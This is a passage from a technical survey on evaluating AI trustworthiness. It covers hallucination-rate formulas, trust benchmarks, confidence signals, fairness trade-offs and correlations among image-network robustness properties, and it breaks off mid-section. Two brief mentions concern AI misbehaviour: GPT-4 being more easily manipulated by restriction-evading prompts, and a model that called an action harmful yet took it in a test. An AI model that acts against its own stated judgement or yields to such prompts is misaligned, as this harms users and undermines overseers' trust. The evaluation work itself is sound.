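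*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place in a given unit, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it doesn't know, the answer counts as "not attempted". This gives four possible outcomes instead of two, and the model abstains in words rather than through a threshold that an engineer sets afterwards.

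A second language model sorts the replies into these four groups. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models. Grading a single number is fairly easy, but grading long transcripts is harder. Im found that one judge's grades were nearly always consistent with each other but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56% of conversations.

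Language models also work as agents, which run commands, edit files or change records over many steps. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes several ways to score such work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs automated tests on the finished result, which check the outcome but not how the agent reached it. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the agent broke a rule along the way, so one agent can get full marks and another zero even if both leave the same records. AA-Briefcase compares finished work in pairs to calculate ratings like those of chess players, so its scores show which model did better but not whether either did well enough.

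### What the broad suites test

*DecodingTrust* (Wang et al., 2023) was one of the first attempts to measure the trustworthiness of language models as a whole. It covers eight areas: toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness. TrustLLM (Huang et al., 2024) names eight principles. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), the TrustLLM benchmark uses over 30 datasets to test six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. TrustLLM doesn't test the other two, transparency and accountability, probably because they depend more on what a company discloses than on what its model writes. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same six principles that TrustLLM tests.

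The items in this table are constructed and simplified, but they show the kind of test that belongs to each dimension.

| Dimension | Test item | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "In what year did this treaty take effect?" | The right year |
| Safety | A request for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | A refusal |
| Toxicity | The start of an angry comment, for the model to continue | A continuation without abuse |
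| Stereotype bias | "Agree or disagree: old people can't learn to use computers." | Not agreeing |
| Fairness | A person's age, sex, race and job: "Does this person earn over $50,000?" | Similar results for each group, over many people |
| Adversarial robustness | "A charmng, clever film": positive or negative? | "Positive", despite the altered word |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | The same review in Shakespearean English | "Positive" again |
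| Privacy | An email containing a phone number, then a stranger's request for that number | Not revealing it |
| Machine ethics | "I promised to fetch my sick neighbour's medicine and went to the cinema instead." | Calling it wrong |

Despite their similar names, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust measure partly different things. Truthfulness is a main dimension of TrustLLM but is not among DecodingTrust's eight, so a model could do well on DecodingTrust and still get many facts wrong.

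Measures within a single dimension can also conflict. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DecodingTrust's fairness test, which combines two measures. Demographic parity difference is how much groups differ in how often the model predicts a high income. Equalized odds difference compares the groups' rates of true and false positives. Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the data earn over $50,000. A model that gets every income right has an odds difference of zero but a parity difference of 0.20, which counts against it. A model that predicts that nobody earns over $50,000 gets a perfect score on both measures.

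Refusals complicate the scores further. A refusal is the right reply to the Wi-Fi request and to a question about something the model cannot know, but it is an error for the film review. In their robustness test, Lu and colleagues also counted replies that fit none of the allowed labels as errors, so part of the score measured whether the model could follow the answer format.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantizing a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model to four bits hardly changed its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but its trustworthiness scores depended on the quantization method. With GPTQ, its adversarial robustness fell by more than 10%, and it also did much worse on ethics and out-of-distribution robustness, partly because some replies were contradictory or invalid. With AWQ, it largely kept its robustness and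 did better on ethics. MMLU accuracy alone would have given little reason to prefer one method over the other.

The two suites' published scores are now out of date. DecodingTrust compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and TrustLLM covered 16 models of its time. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes such suites as snapshots of a single moment. One finding from DecodingTrust is still useful. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was easier to manipulate with prompts written to get round its restrictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 followed misleading instructions more precisely. If so, a general improvement made one kind of failure worse.

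### Token probabilities, stated percentages and repeated samples

An image classifier has one obvious measure of confidence, its largest softmax probability. Researchers use at least three such measures for language models, and *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a formula or a prompt for each.

**Token probability** combines the probabilities that the model gave to the m tokens of its answer:

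confidence = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m)^(1/m)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the confidence, its cube root, is 0.71. Taking the root stops long answers from getting tiny values, but adding three tokens with a probability of 1 would raise the confidence to 0.84 without making the answer any more likely to be right. Without the root, an answer can score low because its probability is split between different wordings. If the model gives "Paris" and "It is Paris" a probability of 0.45 each, the city has a total probability of 0.9, but each reply scores only 0.45.

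A variant called P(True) avoids some of this. The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". Both versions need the token probabilities, which companies do not always provide, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out.

**Stated confidence** is the number a model outputs when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. The method works with any model, but the number is generated text and need not match the token probabilities.

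**Consistency** is the share of replies that give the most common answer when the model receives the same question n times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten replies are "24.8", the confidence is 0.7. This takes n times as much computing, and with free text someone, often using another model, must group the replies that mean the same thing. The method also assumes that a model's answers will vary when it hasn't learned the correct one, but a model that learned a common misconception may repeat the same wrong answer every time.

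### Do the three agree?

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in words with their internal signals on 10 tasks, and found that the two were only weakly aligned on individual answers. The alignment tended to be stronger on easier tasks. Models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, and prompts with cues about attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal signals. Stated confidence could still rank answers usefully when its values were wrong, so the two signals may agree somewhat in ranking without agreeing in value. For example, the smallest Llama-2 model that Rai and colleagues tested had well-calibrated softmax confidence on a task where its stated confidence was far too high.

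*Oops, Wait* (2026) reports strong correlations between reasoning models' stated confidence and a score based on token probabilities. The score is the total probability of tokens that tend to appear in correct reasoning minus that of tokens that tend to appear in incorrect reasoning. It does not use the probability of the answer. A model's stated confidence could therefore follow how well its reasoning seems to be going and still have little to do with the probability of its answer.

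Studies disagree about which signal best predicts whether an answer is right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that consistency was better than stated confidence. The paper then shows that the best signal can change with how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

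Two small studies from 2026 show how this happens. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are imprecise because the models made just nine and eight errors, but there is a clear reason agreement did poorly. For one model, all the samples agreed with four of its nine wrong answers. Since ties count half, that model's AUROC for agreement could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½) / 9 = 0.78, even if the samples had also agreed with every right answer.

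Stated confidence was sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues rephrased the request for it but kept the meaning and the answers the same, it changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a threshold of 0.8 for accepting an answer, 4% to 9% of the decisions changed.

The other study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), used much harder questions. It tested GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, on 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. But stated confidence had the best AURC (lower is better), at 0.30 against 0.44 for consistency. With only 50 questions, any of these differences could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, the model gave a usable percentage for only 3 of 50 problems. Its confidence averaged 92% on a test where it got almost nothing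 right.

An operator therefore can't pick a signal from the literature and assume that it will work. The practical course is to test all the available signals on a few hundred labelled questions like those the system will receive, with the prompt wording used in deployment. Combining the signals may help, since each fails for a different reason, but all three can fail when a model confidently repeats a misconception.

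### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

Some benchmarks skip confidence scores and check whether a model declines to answer when it should. In AA-Omniscience, testers tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer. If c is the number of correct replies, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

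The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Despite its name, it is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. In a constructed example with 100 questions, model X answers all of them and gets 90 right, so its hallucination rate is 10/10, or 100%. Model Y answers 28, gets 20 right and declines the other 72, so its rate is 8/80, or 10%. Yet 29% of Y's answers are wrong, compared with only 10% of X's.

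A model that always declines to answer has a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Such a small model can answer few factual questions correctly, so its score mostly reflects how often it declines.

The overall score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

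Model X scores 80 and model Y scores 12. A model that always declined to answer would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

The firm's autumn results show that a model can rank high in general ability and still have a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in November on an index that combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge. The model was still second the next day, after Google's next release, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly, instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer.

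Two generations of Google's models show a trade-off between overall score and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Gemini 4 Argon on the overall index, but Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon. The last two columns of the table below and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published figures using the two formulas. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

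| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 48 | 17% | 21% |

The gap between Carbon and Argon is too large to be chance, since each rate is calculated from more than 1,200 of the test's 3,000 questions. Whether it makes Carbon less trustworthy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives ten more right answers than Argon and about two and a half more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be true for drug doses but not for a pub quiz.

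The settings in brackets control how much computing a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Companies define their own levels, so "max" for one model may not match "high" for another. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is also at max effort, and "high" was the top level for Argon, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes. The comparison is therefore between models at their highest settings, not with equal amounts of computing. More effort does not necessarily raise the score. On the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up.

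The overall index includes the hallucination rate. One minus the rate has a weight of 5%, and accuracy on the same questions has a weight of 10%. Carbon's higher rate lowered its score by only 0.35 points relative to Argon's, but the rate can decide the order among the top models. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 59. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 50% for Opus 5.5. That difference gave Carbon an advantage of almost two points, so Opus 5.5 would probably have been ahead if the rates had been equal.

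A newer model may guess less or more than an older one. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions and corrected others, and GPT-6 Astra's rate on the new version was 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher on the overall index but had a higher rate, 59%.

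The rate also combines two abilities that the section on failure prediction treated separately. A model may guess often because its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or because it answers even when its confidence is low. The instruction to answer only if confident sets no threshold, so each model applies its own. In the second case, a stricter instruction might be enough. Telling the two cases apart would require a confidence score for every answer as well as the final count.

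### Trust or general capability?

If more capable models score better on every trust benchmark, a buyer learns little from the benchmarks beyond what a test of general capability would show. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. Ren and colleagues propose that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

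TrustLLM also found that more useful models tended to score as more trustworthy. There are two explanations, and each is probably true of some benchmarks. Greater capability may make a model more trustworthy in some respects. For example, a model that knows more facts will get fewer wrong, and it would be odd to reject a truthfulness test because it measures this. Alternatively, the test items may be hard to understand, so that weaker models fail them for reasons unrelated to trust. This seems to be why Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the BBQ bias benchmark ranked models much as reasoning tests did.

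But capability does not fully explain trust benchmark scores. Jackson and colleagues found that overall intelligence did not reliably predict low hallucination rates, and the autumn 2026 results are consistent with that finding. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the uncompressed Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights scored higher than the one with 13 billion on adversarial robustness, fairness and out-of-distribution robustness, but not on ethics. One pair of old models can't show how common such reversals are. Desai and colleagues' comparison of 53 models is better evidence, because the bias benchmarks ranked the models too differently for general capability alone to explain the rankings.

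Researchers have to check each benchmark separately to see whether it adds information beyond general ability. A reasonable test is to compare the trust scores of models with similar general ability. If the scores differ by more than chance, the benchmark measures something other than general ability, though not necessarily the property it is named after.

That last problem concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread weaknesses in how they defined the concept, chose the tasks and scored the results. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests matter most when a benchmark is small. With 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% can easily score from 72% to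 88%, so a four-point lead may be due to chance.

A high machine-ethics score is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent, even if the benchmark is a valid test of moral judgement. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often called an action harmful when asked, yet took that action in a test.

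## Do networks that do well on one property do well on others?

A network that passes one test can fail another. Whether good results tend to go together depends on the pair of properties. Some measures of fairness necessarily conflict mathematically, but for most other pairs, the only way to find out is to measure many networks.

### A conflict that no network can avoid

Suppose a network flags loan applicants who it predicts will default. Three rates describe how it treats a group of people:

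- the predictive value is the share of flagged people who do default;
- the miss rate is the share of defaulters whom the network does not flag;
- the false-positive rate is the share of people who would repay but whom the network flags anyway.

When a larger share of one group defaults than of another (the groups have different base rates), an imperfect network generally can't give both groups equal predictive values as well as equal miss rates and false-positive rates. Both requirements seem reasonable, since the first makes a flag equally likely to be correct in either group and the second gives people who would behave alike the same risk of a wrong decision.

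To see why, take N people with base rate b, predictive value v and miss rate m:

1. bN people default, and the network flags (1 − m)bN of them.
2. These make up a share v of everyone it flags, so it also flags (1 − m)bN × (1 − v)/v people who would repay.
3. In total, (1 − b)N people would repay. Dividing the number in step 2 by this total gives

false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

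If v and m are the same in both groups, the false-positive rates can differ only through b/(1 − b), and they must differ if the base rates do. Here is an example with a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulters (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who would repay | 500 | 800 |
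| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who would repay are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To bring A's false-positive rate down to 5% at the same predictive value, the network would have to miss 80% of A's defaulters.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this result while studying COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS's error rates differed between racial groups. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfied equal predictive value at most cut-offs for "high risk". Since the groups reoffended at different rates, this meant its error rates had to differ. The proof doesn't depend on how a program makes its predictions, so it applies to neural networks too.

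Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities instead of flags. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of defaulters, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated within a group, its average score equals its base rate:

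(1 − b)x + by = b

With a base rate of 50% this becomes x + y = 1, and with 20% it becomes 4x + y = 1. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. So an imperfect network that is calibrated within each group, as multicalibration requires, must fail this test of equal treatment.

The conflict can be avoided, but only in limited cases. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that equal predictive value and equal error rates are compatible if the algorithm makes no false positives. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that predictive values and miss rates can both be equal when base rates differ, as in the example, if false-positive rates are allowed to differ. Better prediction also reduces the conflict. With a predictive value of 0.99 and a miss rate of 0.01, the false-positive rates in the example would be 1% and 0.25%.

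### Nine properties of 326 networks

No such proof links calibration to robustness, or robustness to the use of backgrounds. Hesse and colleagues measured nine properties of 326 publicly available ImageNet networks:

| Property | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary test images classified correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under two gradient attacks (PGD with ten steps, and FGSM, which takes a single step), divided by ordinary accuracy |
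| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| OOD robustness | Accuracy on five sets of sketches, artworks, silhouettes and similar pictures, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration error | Expected calibration error combined with adaptive calibration error |
| Class balance | How little the classes differ in accuracy and in average confidence |
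| Object focus | One minus the loss of accuracy when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class |
| Shape bias | Share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin |
| Size | Number of weights |

When a property had several measurements, Hesse and colleagues usually combined them with a geometric mean. "OOD robustness" here means answering correctly on unusual pictures of known classes. They left out OOD detection, which is recognizing that a picture is unusual, and explainability, because results for these depend on which detector or explanation method a tester adds to the network.

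The table gives the rank correlations. Brackets mark those with a reported p-value of 0.05 or more, which chance could easily explain. Calibration error is the only quality measure where lower is better, so a positive number in its row or column means *worse* calibration goes with higher values of the other property.

| | Accuracy | Adversarial | Corruption | OOD | Calibration error | Class balance | Object focus | Shape bias |
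|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 0.44 | | | | | | | |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | (0.01) | | | | | | |
| OOD robustness | 0.35 | (−0.08) | 0.80 | | | | | |
| Calibration error | −0.12 | (0.07) | (0.08) | 0.25 | | | | |
| Class balance | 0.53 | (0.08) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.49 | | | |
| Object focus | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.47 | (0.09) | 0.57 | | |
| Shape bias | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.52 | |
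| Size | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.43 | (0.11) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Most properties improve together. Excluding calibration and size, 18 of the 21 pairs of properties have a significant positive correlation, and none has a significant negative one. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because many of the 326 networks are closely related and so aren't independent cases.

Even the clear correlations have many exceptions. If the measures roughly follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.80 means that, of two randomly chosen networks, the one more robust to corruptions is also more robust to unusual pictures about 80% of the time. For accuracy and adversarial robustness, which have a correlation of 0.44, the figure is about 65%, where chance would give 50%.

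### Calibration and class balance

Calibration error correlates significantly with only a few other properties, and most of these correlations are unfavorable. Networks with better OOD robustness, stronger shape bias or better class balance tended to be worse calibrated. More accurate networks were very slightly better calibrated, with a correlation of −0.12 between accuracy and calibration error.

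The strongest of these conflicts, 0.49 with class balance, may come partly from how class balance is measured. Half of the measure is how much average confidence (here, the probability given to the correct class) varies between classes. If a network's average is 0.9 for one class and 0.6 for another, halving every confidence reduces the gap from 0.3 to 0.15. The network then scores as more balanced, although it gives the same answers and is now badly underconfident. Measuring class balance by accuracy alone would show how much of the conflict remains without this effect.

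Class balance also differs greatly from fairness in the loan example, because it compares classes such as dog breeds and kitchen tools rather than groups of people. An earlier version of the study called it "fairness", and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it simplifies that concept.

The study also mostly used the networks' confidence as published. In the earlier comparison by Tao and colleagues, temperature scaling changed the calibration ranking almost completely, so a user who recalibrates a network can't rely on this row of the table.

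### Attacks and corruptions

Adversarial robustness had almost no correlation with robustness to corruptions or to unusual pictures. There are at least two reasons to doubt these near-zero correlations, which would be surprising if robustness were a single ability.

The overall results average over groups of networks with opposite trends. Among transformers, those more robust to attacks also tended to be more robust to corruptions and unusual pictures. Among convolutional networks, those more robust to attacks tended to be less robust to both, but only when the networks were trained on standard ImageNet, not on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

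The other is that the attacks were weak. Hesse and colleagues repeated the measurement with AutoAttack, and some apparent gains almost vanished:

| Change to the network | Robustness to simple attacks | Robustness to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| A1, a modern recipe with 600 passes through the data | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |

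Adversarially trained networks scored higher under AutoAttack than under the simple attacks. AutoAttack should be the harder test at the same radius, so the two tests probably used different radii. Even so, only adversarial training greatly improved scores under both. The A1 recipe seems mainly to make the simple attacks fail, much as obscured gradients do.

This could affect the correlations. Up to 57 of the 326 networks were trained with A1 or one of its two shorter versions. All 57 are convolutional and trained on standard ImageNet, and the recipes lowered robustness to corruptions and unusual pictures, so they may explain part of the negative trend in that group. Hesse and colleagues report that every statistically significant conclusion from the full set still held when they switched to AutoAttack, but the two robustness measures had a rank correlation of only 0.64.

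### Why earlier studies disagreed

Several of these correlations contradict earlier findings. Hesse and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the earlier results on networks like those in the original studies:

| Earlier finding | Result with similar networks | Result with many kinds of network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training improves calibration | Reproduced: average ECE of 0.27 without it and 0.09 with it | Calibration tends to get worse |
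| Longer training worsens calibration | Reproduced: average ECE of 0.04 for standard training, 0.10 for 300 passes and 0.08 for 600 | Calibration improves |
| More accurate networks are worse calibrated | Not reproduced | Slight trend in the opposite direction |
| Robustness to attacks goes with robustness to corruptions and unusual pictures | Reproduced: correlations of 0.65 and 0.69 | No significant correlation |

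Three of the four disagreements thus seem to come from the choice of networks. A constructed example shows how this can happen. The figures are robustness scores in per cent.

| Network | Under attack | On corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary 2 | 15 | 55 |
| Ordinary 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Adversarially trained 1 | 50 | 44 |
| Adversarially trained 2 | 55 | 49 |
| Adversarially trained 3 | 60 | 54 |

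The rank correlation is 1 within each group of three networks but −0.26 across all six. Someone choosing among all published networks needs the overall correlation, while a developer committed to one kind of network needs the correlation within that kind.

The reproductions are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The ECE of 0.27 for ordinary networks is oddly high, since Hesse and colleagues give about 0.05 for ResNet-152, a larger ResNet. In the second row, the networks with 600 passes were better calibrated than those with 300, so something else in the new recipes must have raised the error. The failed reproduction in the third row compares only two networks, too few to test a trend.

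*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared a much narrower set of networks, 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, and many correlations from earlier studies disappeared. Networks with a stronger shape bias were clearly less accurate on ordinary test images, whereas Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of +0.26 between shape bias and accuracy across all designs and a strong positive one among convolutional networks.

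A likely reason is that the two sets of networks vary in different ways. Larger networks and larger training sets can raise both accuracy and shape bias, but the 48 ResNet-50s are all the same size and use no extra data. They differ in how they were trained, and some methods, such as adversarial training or training on pictures with scrambled textures, make a network rely on shape by removing texture cues that help on ordinary photographs. People follow shape in about 96% of cases where shape and texture conflict, but the ResNet-50s that were more human-like in this respect were not better all round.

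Gavrikov and Keuper also found that accuracy under attack was unrelated to results on most of their other tests. They did not divide by ordinary accuracy or mix designs, so neither choice can fully explain why the larger study found no link.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that results also disagree because many studies copy scores from earlier publications, some of which prepared the test images differently. Even the software that decompresses a JPEG file can change a score, so they reran every test on one system.

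### Is accuracy behind the correlations?

Two properties can be correlated because a third influences both. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, since it correlates with every other property in the study. It can also create a correlation trivially. A network that gets more clear pictures right will usually get more blurred ones right too, simply because its accuracy was higher before the blurring.

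Hesse and colleagues reduced this effect by dividing the three robustness scores by ordinary accuracy. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on blurred pictures and another's from 60% to 48%. The first has a relative robustness of 0.75 and the second 0.80, so the second loses a smaller share of its right answers. This comparison is useful for studying robustness, but the first network is still the better choice for someone working with blurred pictures, because it gets more of them right.

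The division can also produce odd values. One version of CLIP has an OOD robustness of 1.04, so it did slightly better on the unusual pictures than on ordinary ones.

Dividing by accuracy does not stop accuracy from being a common cause. One can estimate how two properties would correlate among equally accurate networks with a partial correlation:

r(x, y given a) = (r_xy − r_xa × r_ya) / √[(1 − r_xa²)(1 − r_ya²)]

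Here a is accuracy, and each r on the right is a correlation between two properties. The last column below was calculated for this report from the published correlations, on the assumption that the relationships are roughly linear once the networks are ranked.

| Pair | All networks | With accuracy held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption and OOD robustness | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Corruption robustness and class balance | 0.73 | 0.60 |
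| Corruption robustness and object focus | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial robustness and object focus | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial and OOD robustness | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Adversarial and corruption robustness | 0.01 | −0.37 |

Accuracy explains almost none of the link between performance on corruptions and on unusual pictures, but about half of the link between adversarial robustness and object focus. Among equally accurate networks, those that withstand attacks better seem to cope worse with corruptions (last row). This conflict is hidden when all networks are compared, because more accurate networks tend to do better at both. The A1 recipes may exaggerate the conflict because they raised scores against weak attacks, so the calculation would be worth repeating with AutoAttack.

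Hesse and colleagues compared networks trained on standard ImageNet with similar ones trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and found that the larger dataset improved nearly every property. Part of the apparent effect of accuracy on other properties may therefore come from the training data.

### What happens when developers change one network

Developers can't predict from a correlation across networks how improving one property will affect the others. Adversarial training is the clearest example. Across the 326 networks, accuracy and adversarial robustness had a correlation of +0.44. But when Hesse and colleagues compared 11 ordinary networks with adversarially trained counterparts, they found that the training raised adversarial robustness and significantly lowered accuracy.

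Adversarial training also improved average OOD robustness and shape bias, but it reduced class balance. Individual networks can differ from these averages. A standard Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, had an accuracy of 81%, a shape bias of 0.40 and an OOD robustness of 0.56. An adversarially trained version had an accuracy of 77%, a shape bias of 0.77 and an OOD robustness of only 0.50, with about twice the calibration error.

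Corruption and OOD robustness had an even stronger correlation (0.80) across all networks, but vision-language networks did not fit this pattern. These networks, such as CLIP, classify a picture by finding the class name that matches it best. Compared with image-only networks of the same design, they were much better on unusual pictures but worse on corrupted ones. They also had better class balance and a stronger shape bias, but lower accuracy and worse calibration.

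The difference may come from the training data rather than the language component, because the comparison changes both. Web collections contain many drawings and cartoons, so pictures that are unusual for an ImageNet network may be familiar to CLIP. Hesse and colleagues agree that this contributes, but doubt that it fully explains the difference. Vision-language networks took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on the unusual pictures, and the best of them reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best other network trained on a similarly large collection. However, collections of similar size can contain different kinds of pictures.

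The B-cos transform, a change meant to make networks easier to explain, significantly worsened every property except shape bias and size in 12 comparisons. It replaces a network's ordinary weighted sums with an operation that pushes the weights to line up with the input, so that people can see more easily what the network responds to.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared convolutional networks with transformers under both supervised and CLIP training. They warn that ImageNet accuracy alone misses differences that matter for specialised tasks.

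### Do more robust networks protect classes less evenly?

Shah and colleagues also calculated the GREAT Score separately for each class in their 17 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "automobile" had the highest in ten. The networks were trained in different ways, so the likely cause is the pictures, since cats look like dogs and few other classes look like cars.

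They conclude that more robust networks protect classes less evenly, because the gap between the best and worst class tends to be wider in networks with a higher overall score. But their own data support the opposite conclusion if one measures inequality differently. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes the average difference between two classes and divides it by twice the average score, so it measures inequality relative to the overall level. These rank correlations for the 17 CIFAR-10 networks are calculated from the published scores:

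| Measure | Correlation with overall GREAT Score | Correlation with accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst class | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.81 | −0.67 |
| Score of the worst class | 0.93 | 0.74 |

As robustness rises, the gap widens, but relative inequality falls and the worst class gets more protection. Class scores range from 0.05 to 0.16 in the network with the smallest gap, and from 0.34 to 0.65 in the network with the highest overall score. The second network's gap is almost three times as wide, but its worst class scores higher than the first network's best. Few users would prefer the first network for its smaller gap. The gap and the Gini coefficient also moved in opposite directions in the five ImageNet networks, although two of them had at least one class with a score of about zero.

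None of these figures is direct evidence about attacks on particular classes. The GREAT Score depends on a network's confidence, so a network with low confidence throughout will have small scores and therefore small gaps. Attacking each class separately and comparing robust accuracies would be a better test.

The 11 comparisons by Hesse and colleagues are stronger evidence of a conflict because they are between similar networks with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered class balance even on unattacked images. Shah and colleagues tested only networks built to be robust, so their results can't show whether adversarial training lowers class balance. Their results do suggest that, of two robust networks, the one with the higher average score will usually protect its weakest class better too.

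## Combining several measurements into one verdict

A hospital that has measured a network's accuracy, calibration and robustness still has to decide whether to install it. It can restrict the network to some patients or make it abstain on doubtful cases, but it must combine the results into a yes or no for each use. Any way of doing this loses information, such as which property was weakest and how uncertain each measurement was.

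There are three common ways to combine measurements into a verdict. A weighted average lets strength in one property make up for weakness in another. Setting a minimum standard for every property prevents this. A structured argument links each piece of evidence to a claim about the system and usually produces no number.

### A weighted average of nine properties

Hesse and colleagues proposed the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) to rank the 326 image networks in their study. They could not average the raw results, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1 while the number of weights runs into the millions. They also rejected averaging each network's ranks. Ranks hide how large the gaps between networks are, and adding new networks to the study would change them. QUBA instead measures how many standard deviations a network lies from the mean on each property:

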